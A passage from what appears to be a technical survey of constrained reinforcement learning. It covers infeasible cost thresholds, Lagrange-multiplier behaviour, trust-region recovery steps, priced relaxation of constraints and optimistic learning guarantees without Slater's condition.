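| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | 860 | 0.0003 |

CPO's result on Hopper shows that a zero threshold can be compatible with a high reward, even though it leaves no slack. On Point Goal, none of the methods came close to zero cost, but the constraint may still be feasible, because Wagner and colleagues attribute part of the remaining violations to rare cost signals and noisy gradients.

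They also note that with a threshold of zero, the multiplier λ can never decrease, because costs are never negative. Even if a policy has only one collision in 1,000 episodes, λ still rises slowly. The outcome then depends heavily on the initial value of λ. If it is low, training permits unsafe behaviour for a long time, and if it is high, the agent can become too cautious for the rest of training.

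When Wagner and colleagues raised the threshold to 15 for the existing methods, rewards on the harder tasks rose modestly, but safety clearly worsened. On the easier tasks, the agents used up the extra allowance without earning substantially more reward.

### Recovery steps in trust-region methods

CPO reacts to infeasibility in another way. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, designed it to keep each policy close to the constraint throughout training. Each update looks for the highest estimated return among policies that meet the threshold and lie within a small distance δ of the current policy, measured by KL divergence. This neighbourhood is the trust region. After such an update, the new policy's cost exceeds the threshold by at most

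√(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε bounds how much the new policy's choice of action in any one state changes the expected cost relative to the old policy. The guarantee is loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows an excess of 140, although discounted costs between 0 and 1 per step cannot exceed 100. It also applies only if the trust region contains a policy that meets the estimated constraint.

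If CPO finds no policy within the trust region that satisfies the constraint, it takes a recovery step, which minimises the cost within that region and ignores the reward. If no policy at all can satisfy the constraint and the estimates are accurate, every update is a recovery step. No multiplier builds up over time, but the task reward never influences training.

Recovery can also leave the agent stuck at a low reward even when the constraint is feasible. Wagner and colleagues give an example in which the agent earns its reward by entering a second state, where one action is safe and the other has a cost. The best policy always enters and then acts safely. An untrained agent sometimes picks the costly action, so a recovery step never makes entering more likely. If the agent initially enters with probability 0.3, it can never earn more than 30% of the best return, even after it learns to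 act safely. In one benchmark task, most updates by CPO and its variant C-TRPO were at right angles to the direction of higher reward or pointed away from it, which suggests that both methods spent much of their training in recovery.

SB-TRPO avoids separate recovery steps by requiring each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region (75% in the main experiments), so the rest of the update can increase the reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that, for finite problems with exact updates, the cost converges to the lowest achievable value, even if that is positive, and the return converges to the highest achievable at that cost. In the fast/slow example, the agent would end up always playing slow, whatever the threshold.

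Other variants change what the recovery step optimises. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) includes the reward gradient in this step, so that the policy loses less return while it recovers. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) limits both the expected cost and a high quantile of the cost. If the trust region contains no policy that meets the limit on expected cost, the update reduces expected cost first. If only the stricter quantile limit cannot be met, the update moves towards meeting it while keeping the expected cost within its limit. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) builds on the result that, in convex problems, adding a quadratic penalty makes the iterates approach the solution of the closest feasible problem.

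### Telling infeasibility from other failures

A growing multiplier is, on its own, weak evidence that a constraint is infeasible. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a counterexample with a cost threshold of 0. The safe action has a reward and cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward and cost of 1. The agent plans with a learned model whose training data never included the unsafe event, so the model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. Actual costs keep raising the multiplier, but the predicted penalty stays at 0 because the multiplier is applied to a predicted cost of 0. The agent therefore always chooses the unsafe action, and the multiplier grows forever, even though always choosing the safe action would satisfy the constraint.

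A multiplier that levels off does not prove that the constraints can be met, either. According to *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026), the multiplier converges to its optimal value if the step sizes shrink but their sum is infinite. When that value is finite, the resulting policy is feasible under the paper's assumptions. MetaL's multiplier levelled off on an unsolvable task because its step size had collapsed. The multiplier λ can also look flat when the step sizes meet the paper's condition. With a step size of 1/k at update k, a shortfall of 0.1 adds only about 0.23 to λ for every tenfold increase in the number of updates. Dividing the change in λ by the sum of the step sizes over the same period recovers the shortfall.

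Oscillation is easier to recognise, because the cost keeps crossing the threshold. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to multipliers that lag behind the policy, making the penalty alternately too weak and too strong. If the constraint is infeasible and the cost is measured accurately, the cost cannot keep crossing the threshold, because no policy has a cost below it.

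| Cause | Multiplier | Measured cost | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible constraint | Rises steadily or stays at its cap | Levels off above the threshold | Training on cost alone gets no lower |
| Slow learning | Rises, but by less and less | Still falling | More policy steps at the same λ reduce it |
| Oscillation | Rises and falls | Crosses the threshold repeatedly | Smaller multiplier steps reduce the swings |
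| Cap too low | Stays at its cap | Levels off above the threshold | Raising the cap lowers the cost |
| Cost model misses events | Rises steadily or stays at its cap | Levels off above the threshold | Predicted cost is well below measured cost |
| Exploration noise | Rises slowly | Slightly above the threshold | The policy meets the threshold without exploration |

The multiplier bound is another check when there is a single constraint. If the policy step is exact, λ cannot exceed the bound by more than the size of one update. Suppose a designer of the fast/slow system believes some policy has zero cost, which would give a margin of 0.1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the optimal multiplier could be at most 1/0.1 = 10. When λ exceeds 10 by more than one update, after about 8,900 updates, the designer knows the belief is wrong. With a neural network, the policy step could be failing instead.

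If the agent trains on cost alone and the cost stays above the threshold, this is strong evidence of infeasibility only when several runs from different starting points reach the same cost. With several constraints, the designer can also rescale the growing multipliers to sum to 1 and try them as weights in the infeasibility test from the previous section.

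## Relaxing constraints at a stated price

When no policy meets the threshold, ordinary primal-dual training still ends with a violation, and its size depends on the cap, the step size or the moment training stops. A designer can instead let the algorithm raise the threshold by an amount ξ ≥ 0 and charge it a price h(ξ) in units of return:

maximise R(π) − h(ξ) over π and ξ, subject to C(π) ≤ d + ξ.

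The price is zero at ξ = 0, and each further unit of relaxation raises it by at least as much as the one before. If costs are bounded, any policy is strictly feasible in the relaxed problem when paired with a ξ larger than the amount by which its cost exceeds the threshold. Slater's condition therefore holds for the relaxed problem even if no policy can meet the original threshold, or if the threshold is zero and the cost is never negative.

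### The point where price and multiplier meet

*Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) developed this idea for CMDPs. It is meant for designers who do not know which thresholds are achievable, for example when splitting a budget among many users. *Resilient Control* (2020) had already applied the idea to control problems, and *Resilient Constrained Learning* had applied it to tasks such as image classification. The word "resilient" comes from ecology, where it describes systems that adapt to disruption by changing how they operate.

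Ding, Huan and Ribeiro call a relaxation ξ a resilient equilibrium when its marginal price h′(ξ) equals the multiplier of the relaxed constraint. This multiplier is the slope of the curve v, which gives the best return available at each threshold. As ξ grows, the slope never rises, because v is concave, and the marginal price never falls. They prove that an equilibrium exists, that it is unique if the price is strictly convex, and that solving the relaxed problem finds it.

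For the delivery robot, the slope is 5 at every threshold between 0.2 and 1.0. With a price of 50ξ², the marginal price is 100ξ, which equals 5 at ξ = 0.05. Under a threshold of 0.6, the robot therefore has 0.65 expected collisions and a return of 8.25, minus a price of 0.125. The algorithm relaxes the threshold even though it was feasible, because the marginal price is below the slope until ξ reaches 0.05.

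The first algorithm, ResPG-PD, adds a step to the primal-dual loop that updates the relaxation ξ to ξ + η(λ − h′(ξ)). The multiplier step then compares the cost with d + ξ instead of d.

With exact gradients and a step size of 1/√T, the objective (return minus the penalty for relaxing the constraints) falls short of its optimum by at most a constant times 1/√T, averaged over T iterations. The average violation of the relaxed threshold d + ξ is also at most a constant times 1/√T. Methods without relaxation have the same rate.

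The algorithm also keeps λ below a cap, which comes from applying the usual multiplier bound to the relaxed problem. In the fast/slow example with a threshold of 0.1, no policy can meet the constraint, so the original problem has no finite cap. With a penalty of 50ξ² for relaxing the constraint by ξ, the best choice is to play slow with ξ = 0.1, for a net value of −0.5. Playing slow with ξ = 0.1 + m is strictly feasible with margin m and has a net value of −50(0.1 + m)². Dividing the difference between the two values by m gives a cap of 10 + 50m.

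The second algorithm, ResOPG-PD, takes a trial step, then computes the real update from the gradients at the trial point, which damps oscillation. Its last policy and relaxation come within ε of optimal after about 1/ε² iterations, up to a constant that depends on the problem. This guarantee requires a strongly convex penalty for relaxing the constraints, a positive starting probability for every state, and a unique optimal distribution of state visits.

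Ding, Huan and Ribeiro tested ResPG-PD and ResOPG-PD on infeasible thresholds. In a random problem with 20 states and γ = 0.9, the agent had to collect a discounted utility of 8, but no policy could collect more than about 5.56. They penalized a relaxation of ξ by αξ², and raising α from 0.03 to 1 reduced the relaxation. ResOPG-PD converged at every α they tried, while ResPG-PD oscillated at α = 0.03.

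The second test used the three-region patrol with γ = 0.9, which gives the agent 10 units of discounted time. The thresholds required 7 units in one region and 7.5 in another. Both algorithms relaxed one threshold more than the other, and neither ignored the constraints or the reward entirely.

In a larger patrol on a 10 × 10 grid, a version without relaxation never visited the area that gave the reward. ResOPG-PD divided its time among all three areas and earned more reward. These experiments do not test neural networks or learning from samples, which Ding, Huan and Ribeiro leave to future work.

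### A quadratic price regularises the dual

Let the price be ξ²/(2μ), where a smaller μ makes relaxation more expensive. The Lagrangian of the relaxed problem is

R(π) − ξ²/(2μ) − λ(C(π) − d − ξ) = L(π,λ) + λξ − ξ²/(2μ).

For a fixed λ, the last two terms are largest at ξ = μλ, where they add up to μλ²/2. The dual problem is therefore to minimise D(λ) + μλ²/2. The algorithm doesn't have to track ξ, because the multiplier determines it. The multiplier step becomes

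λ ← (1 − ημ)λ + η(C(π) − d),

or zero if the result is negative. The factor 1 − ημ makes old violations fade from the multiplier. If G is the largest possible size of C(π) − d and ημ is at most 1, a multiplier that starts at zero never exceeds G/μ, whether or not the constraint is feasible.

*A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) uses the same substitution for networks in which each layer must reduce the loss by a set fraction. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) extends it to augmented Lagrangians, which already include a quadratic penalty. The method of Yu, Song and colleagues also relaxes constraints this way. It adds λ²/(2β) to the multiplier's objective, which corresponds to a penalty of βξ²/2 for relaxing a constraint by ξ.

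In the fast/slow example at threshold 0.1, D(λ) equals −0.1λ for λ above 1.25. With μ = 0.01, the regularised dual is −0.1λ + 0.005λ², which is smallest at λ = 10. The relaxation is then ξ = 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which raises the threshold to 0.2, the cost of always playing slow.

The multiplier λ can take a long time to settle. With η = 0.01, each update closes 0.01% of the remaining distance, so λ needs about 45,000 updates to come within 0.1 of its final value. A larger μ speeds this up, but when μ exceeds 0.08, the penalty for relaxing the constraint is so small that the agent starts to play fast. With μ = 0.4, it plays fast half the time, and its cost is 0.6.

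### How far a feasible limit moves

Suppose some policy meets the original threshold, and let π* be the best one. Let R, without a policy in brackets, be the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. In the relaxed problem, π* is still available with ξ = 0 and no price, so the relaxed solution (π, ξ) must do at least as well:

R(π) − ξ²/(2μ) ≥ R(π*).

The price ξ²/(2μ) is therefore at most R(π) − R(π*), which is at most R. Rearranging gives

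ξ ≤ √(2Rμ).

The argument uses bounded returns and one feasible policy, which need not be strictly feasible. For R = 10 and μ = 0.0005, the violation is at most √0.01 = 0.1, and the return is at least as high as the original optimum.

A tight bound requires large multipliers. Since λ = ξ/μ, the multiplier in this example can reach 200. Reducing the guaranteed violation to 0.01 requires making μ a hundred times smaller. The multiplier can then reach 2,000, which widens the range of the penalised reward.

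If the original problem has an optimal multiplier λ*, the violation is also at most μλ*. For the robot, this bound is 5μ, or 0.0025 at μ = 0.0005. Example B (reward √a, cost a, threshold 0) has no optimal multiplier, but its relaxed version does. At μ = 0.0005, that multiplier is about 7.9 and the violation is about 0.004, below the square-root bound of 0.032.

The square-root bound can be nearly tight. In the finite version of example C, the agent receives a reward of 1 for any positive action, and the smallest positive action has a cost of 0.01. With μ = 0.0001, the best relaxed policy always takes that action. It violates the constraint by 0.01, and the bound is 0.014.

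### Whether the last-iterate analysis still needs slack

Lu and colleagues add the same term, μλ²/2, to the dual in their analysis of the last policy from training. They prove that at the regularised optimum each constraint's violation equals μ times its multiplier, the same relation ξ = μλ. This step of the proof does not require a strictly feasible policy.

Their convergence theorems nevertheless assume Slater's condition to bound the multipliers. With that bound, the violation is proportional to μ, so μ can be proportional to the target error ε. For a feasible problem without slack, the square-root bound could control the violation instead, but μ would then have to shrink like ε² in the worst case. The theorems do not cover this variant, and a smaller μ would probably require more iterations.

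In their analysis, the quadratic term also reduces the number of gradient evaluations needed for convergence from about 1/ε⁴ to about 1/ε² when the algorithm solves each policy step almost completely. Errors from earlier policy steps then shrink geometrically instead of accumulating.

### Linear prices and exact penalties

With a linear penalty wξ, the relaxation adds (λ − w)ξ to the Lagrangian. The maximum of this term over ξ ≥ 0 is zero if λ ≤ w and infinite otherwise, so the dual of the relaxed problem is the original dual with λ capped at w. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) proves this for constraints that must hold at every data point. A designer who caps a multiplier is therefore applying a linear penalty to violations, perhaps without intending to.

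A linear penalty, unlike a quadratic one, can keep the optimal policy within the original limit when that limit is feasible. If the duality gap is zero, a policy that exceeds the limit by x has a return of at most R* + λ*x. Subtracting the penalty wx leaves at most R* − (w − λ*)x. If w is larger than λ*, any violation therefore makes the policy worse than the original optimum, and the penalty is called exact.

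An exact penalty requires a finite λ* but does not require slack, so example A has an exact penalty at threshold 0.2 and example B has none. *CSPO* notes that quadratic penalties generally become exact only as their weight goes to infinity, and that large weights can increase gradient variance and make policies too cautious.

The table shows the robot's expected collisions under several prices. At a threshold of 0.1, the corridor's 0.2 collisions are the lowest possible.

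| Price of relaxation | Collisions, threshold 0.6 | Collisions, threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10ξ | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 4ξ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ξ²/(2μ), μ = 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.2 |
| ξ²/(2μ), μ = 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

The price of 4ξ fails in the same way as a multiplier cap of 4, while the quadratic prices fail more gradually.

Since λ* is usually unknown, designers try to keep it small. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) uses a linear penalty for constraint violations in a driving controller that repeatedly plans a short way ahead. The constraints have to be relaxed because some violations are unavoidable, for example just before a crash. The method fixes the sum of the weights on the controller's other goals. This keeps the multipliers bounded, so one fixed penalty weight stays above them in practice.

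*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) cites a proof that a large enough finite penalty gives the same solutions as requiring an agent to stay in states from which it can avoid failure. The paper's own analysis includes a bonus for randomness in the objective and uses penalties to obtain approximate safety instead.

### Ranking instead of pricing

A ranked method first finds the smallest achievable violation and then maximises return among the policies that achieve it. For a finite CMDP with known transition probabilities, this can be done with two linear programs. The first-phase problem minimises t, the largest excess over any threshold. The second program maximises return with every threshold raised by t, or left unchanged if t is negative. For the robot, this gives 0.6 collisions at a threshold of 0.6 and 0.2 collisions at a threshold of 0.1, and no one has to choose a price for violations.

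The drawback is that even a tiny reduction in violation outweighs any loss of return. Suppose the robot had a third route with 0.199 collisions and a return of 0. At a threshold of 0.1, a ranked method would choose it over the corridor, giving up 6 units of return to avoid 0.001 collisions. When violations are estimated from samples, estimation error could determine the choice.

Designers can also rank the constraints. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* does this for policies trained to imitate an expert. The method gives each group of constraints its own penalty weight and lets the ratio of the low-priority weight to the high-priority weight shrink to zero. In the limit, the policy satisfies the high-priority constraints, violates the others as little as possible, and, within those limits, imitates the expert as closely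 as it can. If all the constraints are compatible, the method solves the original problem.

The convergence theorem requires a convex problem and high-priority constraints that are feasible on their own. It also assumes that no direction allows indefinite improvement, that numerical errors shrink fast enough, and that the penalty weights add up to infinity over time.

The experiment used a simulated car on an oval track, where a pedestrian sometimes stepped onto the crosswalk when the car was close. Stopping in time could require exceeding the acceleration limit of 2.5. The expert braked at a random rate between 2 and 3 and sometimes hit the pedestrian. A neural network learned from 1,000 of the expert's drives, and the researchers tested each version in 2,000 runs.

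| Policy | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Expert | 18% |
| Acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Both constraints, equal weights | 14% |
| Pedestrian safety ranked first | 0% |

With equal weights, the car violated both constraints less than the expert did but did not fully satisfy either. This outcome matches the theorem's prediction, although the theorem does not strictly apply because training a neural network is not a convex problem.

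### The dispute over softening safety limits

Boero and colleagues give a reason to keep requirements separate from objectives: in a weighted sum, a gain in one term can offset a violation of another. Relaxing a constraint at a stated penalty allows the same trade-off, so enough reward can override a safety limit.

Hounie and colleagues found that a low penalty for relaxing constraints can make a language model much less safe. They fine-tuned a small model to refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, with a constraint on every prompt and a penalty of β times the mean squared relaxation. A classifier rated 96% of the model's responses to a safety test as harmless without relaxation, 77% at β = 20, and 60% at β = 10. In exchange, relaxation kept the model closer to a helpful reference model, reducing the KL divergence from 0.2 to 0.12 at β = 20 and 0.087 at β = 10. Most of the additional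 harmful responses were avoidable, since the model trained without relaxation gave far fewer.

Relaxation still compared well with some alternatives. A model trained to meet its constraint only on average gave harmless responses 78% of the time, about the same as the relaxed model at β = 20, but its KL divergence was higher, at 5.

Defenders of relaxation reply that a limit no policy can meet will be broken anyway. *Resilient Control* argues that its relaxation breaks requirements "in a parsimonious manner" and keeps a system working when disruptions are too severe for the original limits. Without a stated penalty for relaxation, the designer has no direct control over which limit the system breaks or by how much.

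The language model that cannot recognise harmful requests illustrates this control. Its harm must be at most 0.02 and its helpfulness at least 0.5, but it cannot meet both limits at once. Suppose the only aim is to minimise the total price of relaxing them.

| Rule for relaxing | Requests answered | Harm | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quadratic prices | 55% | 0.055 | 0.50 |
| Harm priced 100 times higher | 36% | 0.036 | 0.32 |
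| Harm ranked first | 20% | 0.020 | 0.18 |

Setting equal penalties per unit of violation almost triples the permitted harm and leaves helpfulness just below its minimum. This happens because the two measures have different scales, and answering more requests raises helpfulness nine times as fast as harm. Penalties therefore give the designer control only if the designer first works out what a unit of each violation means.

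The shape of the penalty for relaxing constraints also affects how violations are distributed. Quadratic penalties tend to spread them over many constraints, while linear penalties tend to concentrate them on a few. Boero and colleagues use linear penalties to handle noisy data. In a curve-fitting example, capping the multipliers at 1.3 relaxed the constraints at a small fraction of the data points and produced a smoother curve that generalised better. This is a good reason to relax constraints that faulty measurements have made too strict, but it doesn't justify relaxing constraints that protect people from rare dangers.

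The argument for relaxing constraints is convincing when a limit is infeasible, but it does not justify the robot's extra 0.05 collisions, because the threshold of 0.6 was feasible. When the limit is feasible, a ranked method or a linear penalty with a coefficient above λ* avoids such violations if the algorithm solves the problem accurately. With any of these methods, the designer can record the final ξ and treat a persistently positive value as a sign that the limit needs review.

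One compromise is to limit how far a constraint can be relaxed. *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) describes this for a chemical process whose product concentration should stay below 2.4 moles per litre. The controller may plan to exceed this limit by up to a fixed amount, with a linear penalty for doing so. The relaxed limit must be feasible, or the original difficulty returns. Even then, the real process may exceed both limits because the controller's predictions ignore disturbances.

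## Learning guarantees that do not need a strictly feasible policy

Primal-dual methods need slack because they enforce the constraint through a multiplier, and slack bounds that multiplier. A learner that handles the constraint directly has no multiplier to bound. If it knew the costs and transition probabilities of a finite CMDP, it could solve the linear program over occupancy measures, which requires only that some policy be feasible. Otherwise, it can estimate the costs and probabilities and optimise over all policies that could still be feasible given the uncertainty.

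### Keeping every policy that may be feasible

The fast/slow example with a threshold of 0.2 has no slack, because the only feasible policy always plays slow and has a cost of exactly 0.2. Suppose the learner estimates the cost of slow as 0.21 and the cost of fast as 0.98, each within 0.05 of the true cost. Under these estimates no policy is feasible, so the learner subtracts the margin of 0.05 from each, which gives optimistic costs of 0.16 and 0.93.

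An optimistic cost is never above the true cost, so every feasible policy passes the test, but some infeasible policies pass too. Here the test allows the learner to play fast with probability up to 0.052, and the learner uses the full 0.052 because fast earns more reward. The true cost of this policy is about 0.242, which exceeds the limit by 0.042.

If every estimate is within b of the truth, the optimistic cost is at most 2b below the true cost, so the violation is at most 2b. The margin b shrinks like 1/√n after n observations, and the sum of 1/√n over T episodes is about 2√T. Total violation is therefore of order √T, and the average violation per episode falls like 1/√T. An action the learner rarely takes keeps a wide margin but contributes little to the expected cost.

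The same test can show that a constraint is infeasible. With a threshold of 0.1, no policy passes once the optimistic cost of slow rises above 0.1. If no policy passes, then none is feasible, as long as the true costs lie within their margins.

### Optimistic linear programming

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) applied this idea to episodes of H steps with unknown transition probabilities. Before each episode, its algorithm, OptCMDP, makes the estimated rewards and costs optimistic and forms the set of transition models that fit the data within a margin. It then searches for the policy and model that together give the highest reward while meeting every threshold.

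This search multiplies policy probabilities by transition probabilities, so it is not linear. The algorithm makes it linear by using one variable for each combination of step, state, action and next state. The margins on the transition probabilities become linear inequalities, and dividing the variables recovers the policy and the model.

The proof assumes only that a feasible policy exists. If the true CMDP lies within the margins, the true optimal policy passes the optimistic test, so the program has a solution and its predicted return is at least the true optimum. Any shortfall in the actual return and any violation must then come from estimation error. After K episodes, regret and positive violation are both at most of order √(SNH⁴K), plus a term that grows logarithmically with K, where S is the number of states and N is the largest number of possible next states. The regret bound holds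 even if episodes with unusually high returns do not offset the others.

The main drawback of OptCMDP is the computation it needs. With A actions, its linear program has on the order of S²AH variables, or 2 million for 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps. A variant, OptCMDP-bonus, needs only about 20,000. It uses the estimated transition model unchanged and allows for errors in the model by making the costs more optimistic. Its guarantee has the same leading term, but with 10 possible next states the other term is about 4.8 trillion, compared with 9 million for OptCMDP, ignoring constants and logarithms.

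Efroni and colleagues also analysed two methods that use Lagrange multipliers and need even less computation. They had to assume Slater's condition for these methods, and could bound only the signed total violation, in which safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. They suspected that this weakness came from the methods themselves rather than from the proof, but later work has bounded the positive violation of other primal-dual methods.

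### Rewards that change between episodes

OptCMDP assumes that rewards and costs come from fixed distributions. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, allow rewards to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. They subtract the threshold from the cost in advance, so per-step costs lie between −1 and 1 and a feasible policy has an expected total of at most zero. Their algorithm, WC-OPS, repeats these steps in each episode:

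1. Run the current policy and record the rewards and costs along its path.
2. Estimate the loss, which is 1 minus the reward, for each state-action pair on the path. To do this, divide the observed loss by an upper limit on the probability of visiting the pair, plus a small constant. Unvisited pairs get an estimate of zero. A pair visited in one episode out of ten thus counts about ten times as much when it is visited.
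3. Update the estimated cost ĝ of each visited pair to (1 − β)ĝ + βg, where g is the new observation, β = (1 + Γ)/n and n is the number of visits so far. Γ is zero unless the total observed violation passes a limit that grows like √t after t episodes. While Γ is zero, ĝ is an ordinary average.
4. Subtract a margin b from each estimated cost.
5. Update the set of plausible transition models, with margins that also shrink like 1/√n.
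6. Consider only the occupancy measures q that fit a plausible model and keep every optimistic total cost at or below zero. Among these, choose the one that minimises the estimated loss plus KL(q‖q′)/η, where q′ is the current occupancy measure and η is a step size.

With k constraints, T episodes and failure parameter δ, the margin in step 4 is

b = √( 2 ln(2kSAT/δ) / n ).

With one constraint, 10 states, 2 actions, a million episodes and δ = 0.001, the margin falls from 0.70 after 100 visits to 0.07 after 10,000.

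The KL term in the last step keeps the policy from changing too quickly. This matters when rewards change arbitrarily, because the policy that has done best so far may do badly in the next episode, and this can happen in every episode. If rewards come from a fixed distribution, a learner can safely switch straight to the policy that looks best.

If costs come from a fixed distribution, Γ should stay at zero, because otherwise the estimates would follow random fluctuations. Stradi and colleagues prove by induction that it does. While Γ is zero, the estimates are ordinary averages and the margins are valid, which keeps the observed violation below the limit. Γ is therefore still zero in the next episode.

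With high probability, every truly feasible occupancy measure therefore stays in the set, and plain feasibility keeps the set non-empty. The standard analysis of this kind of update then bounds regret against the best feasible policy. For episodes of L steps, the two guarantees are

regret ≤ 14LS² √( 2AT ln(S²AT/δ) ),

positive violation ≤ 18LS √( 2AT ln(2kSAT/δ) ).

Neither guarantee contains the slack. They do not contradict the lower bounds for learning with zero violation, because they allow a small average violation that shrinks over time.

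The constants in these bounds are large. With episodes of 5 steps, the violation can never exceed 5 per episode. For the same 10 states and 2 actions, the violation bound falls below this limit only after about 3.3 million episodes, and the regret bound becomes informative only after about 250 million. The guarantees are useful for their rate and because they do not assume a strictly feasible policy, but they are not useful for predicting the outcome of a particular run.

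### How the earlier bounds depended on slack

*Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2025) introduced PDB-PS, the predecessor of WC-OPS. PDB-PS uses multipliers and does not need the slack ρ as an input. When costs come from a fixed distribution, its regret and signed violation are both at most of order √T/ρ² if the slack is large enough, and at most of order T^(3/4) otherwise.

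Both bounds are √T times the largest multiplier. For episodes of H steps and k constraints, the multipliers stay below 112kH²/ρ² without a cap if the slack is large enough. The proof relies on policy and multiplier updates with low regret over every interval of episodes, not just over the whole run. When the slack is small, the algorithm caps each multiplier at T^(1/4), which gives the rate T^(3/4).

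The table compares the rates for a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The corresponding figure for WC-OPS is 1,000 in every row.

| Slack ρ | √T/ρ² | T^(3/4) | Smaller bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 31,600 | √T/ρ² |
| 0.2 | 25,000 | 31,600 | √T/ρ² |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 31,600 | T^(3/4) |
| 0.01 | 10 million | 31,600 | T^(3/4) |
| 0 | None | 31,600 | T^(3/4) |

The two rates are equal when the slack ρ is T^(−1/8). This value falls very slowly as the number of episodes T grows, from 0.32 at 10,000 episodes to 0.18 at a million and 0.1 at 100 million.

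The constants make the first bound even harder to use. The theorem requires ρ to be at least H√(112k) T^(−1/8), and ρ cannot exceed H. With one constraint, the largest possible slack therefore requires about 157 million episodes (112⁴), and a slack of 10% of H requires about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. For almost any realistic run, the proven rate of PDB-PS is T^(3/4), whether or not Slater's condition holds.

PDB-PS needs less computation than WC-OPS because it updates the policy one state at a time, whereas WC-OPS solves a convex optimisation problem after every episode. If two successive steps have 100 possible states each and the agent has 10 actions, that problem needs 100,000 variables for the transitions between those steps alone. WC-OPS and its guarantees are also limited to finitely many states and actions.

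### Experiments with WC-OPS

Stradi and colleagues tested WC-OPS on small synthetic problems, with about 10 runs per experiment. When rewards and costs came from fixed distributions, its regret was similar to OptCMDP's and lower than that of the primal-dual method of Efroni and colleagues. In one experiment it also violated the constraints clearly less than either method, while in another all three had similar violations.

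When rewards changed adversarially but the cost distributions stayed fixed, WC-OPS had lower regret than OptCMDP and about the same constraint violation. This result best supports the more cautious policy update. In the fully adversarial tests, WC-OPS did better on reward than a greedy method that used plain averages without margins, with similar violation.

The experiments do not include PDB-PS, so they do not show how much of the improvement in the bounds appears in practice. They also do not vary the slack systematically, which would test the paper's main claim most directly.

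### Constraints that change between episodes

If the costs can also change arbitrarily, no algorithm can keep both regret and total violation sublinear against the best policy that satisfies the constraints on average. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu proved this in 2009, and a small example shows why. A risky action has a reward of 1 in every episode, while a safe action has a reward and cost of 0. The risky action has a cost of 1 throughout the first half of the run and either −1 or 1 throughout the second. If the second-half cost is −1, always taking the risky action gives an average cost of 0 and satisfies the constraint, so an algorithm with sublinear regret must take it in nearly every episode of the first half. The first half is identical in both cases, so the algorithm does the same when the cost stays at 1, and its total violation then grows linearly because neither action has a negative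 cost to offset it.

If the cost becomes −1, always taking the risky action satisfies the constraint on average and earns a reward of T. To compete with that, the learner must take the risky action almost every time in the first half, before it can tell whether the cost will change. If the cost stays at 1, this creates a violation of about T/2 that later episodes cannot offset.

WC-OPS therefore guarantees only a fraction, ρ/(1 + ρ), of the best reward achievable without constraints, up to a regret of order √T. The slack ρ is defined more strictly here, as the largest margin, at most 1, that some policy maintains in every episode, for every constraint and in every state-action pair the policy uses.

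The fraction comes from mixing two policies. Follow the strictly safe policy with probability 1/(1 + ρ) and any other policy with probability ρ/(1 + ρ). The first has a cost of at most −ρ per step and the second at most 1, so the mixture's cost is at most

(−ρ + ρ)/(1 + ρ) = 0.

The mixture is therefore feasible however the costs change. Because rewards are never negative, it also earns at least ρ/(1 + ρ) of the other policy's reward. This fraction is one half for ρ = 1, about 9% for ρ = 0.1 and about 1% for ρ = 0.01. Without slack (ρ = 0), the guaranteed fraction is zero, but the signed violation is still at most of order √T.

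PDB-PS guarantees a fraction of order ρ/(ρ + H), where ρ is the margin over the whole episode. With a margin of 0.1 at each of 10 steps, the PDB-PS and WC-OPS formulas both give 1/11, but the WC-OPS fraction is of the unconstrained optimum, which is at least as high as the constrained one. PDB-PS can have the stronger guarantee when the margin is uneven. If one of the 10 steps has a cost of 0 under every policy and the other nine can each have a cost of −1, the PDB-PS formula gives 9/19 and the WC-OPS formula gives 0.

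Stradi and colleagues also show that the impossibility result does not apply with a weaker benchmark. If the benchmark policy must satisfy the constraints in every episode, not only on average, PDB-PS again has regret of order √T/ρ² or T^(3/4).

In the adversarial analysis of WC-OPS, the cost estimate gives recent costs more weight when Γ rises above zero. After 100 visits, for example, Γ = 9 raises the weight of the newest observation from 1% to 10%. As written, the formula lets this weight exceed 1 for pairs with few visits. The estimate is then no longer an average of past costs, although the proofs treat it as one. Capping the weight at 1 would probably fix this. The regret and positive-violation bounds for fixed cost distributions are unaffected because Γ stays at zero there.

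### Switching between reward and cost

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) avoids both multipliers and large optimisation problems. In each iteration, the algorithm estimates the current policy's expected costs. If every cost is at most its threshold plus a tolerance η, the algorithm stores the policy and takes one step to increase the return. Otherwise, it takes one step to reduce a cost that is too high. At the end, it returns a randomly chosen stored policy. For the delivery robot, this rule shifts the policy towards the lobby until the expected number of collisions exceeds 0.6 + η, then back towards the corridor.

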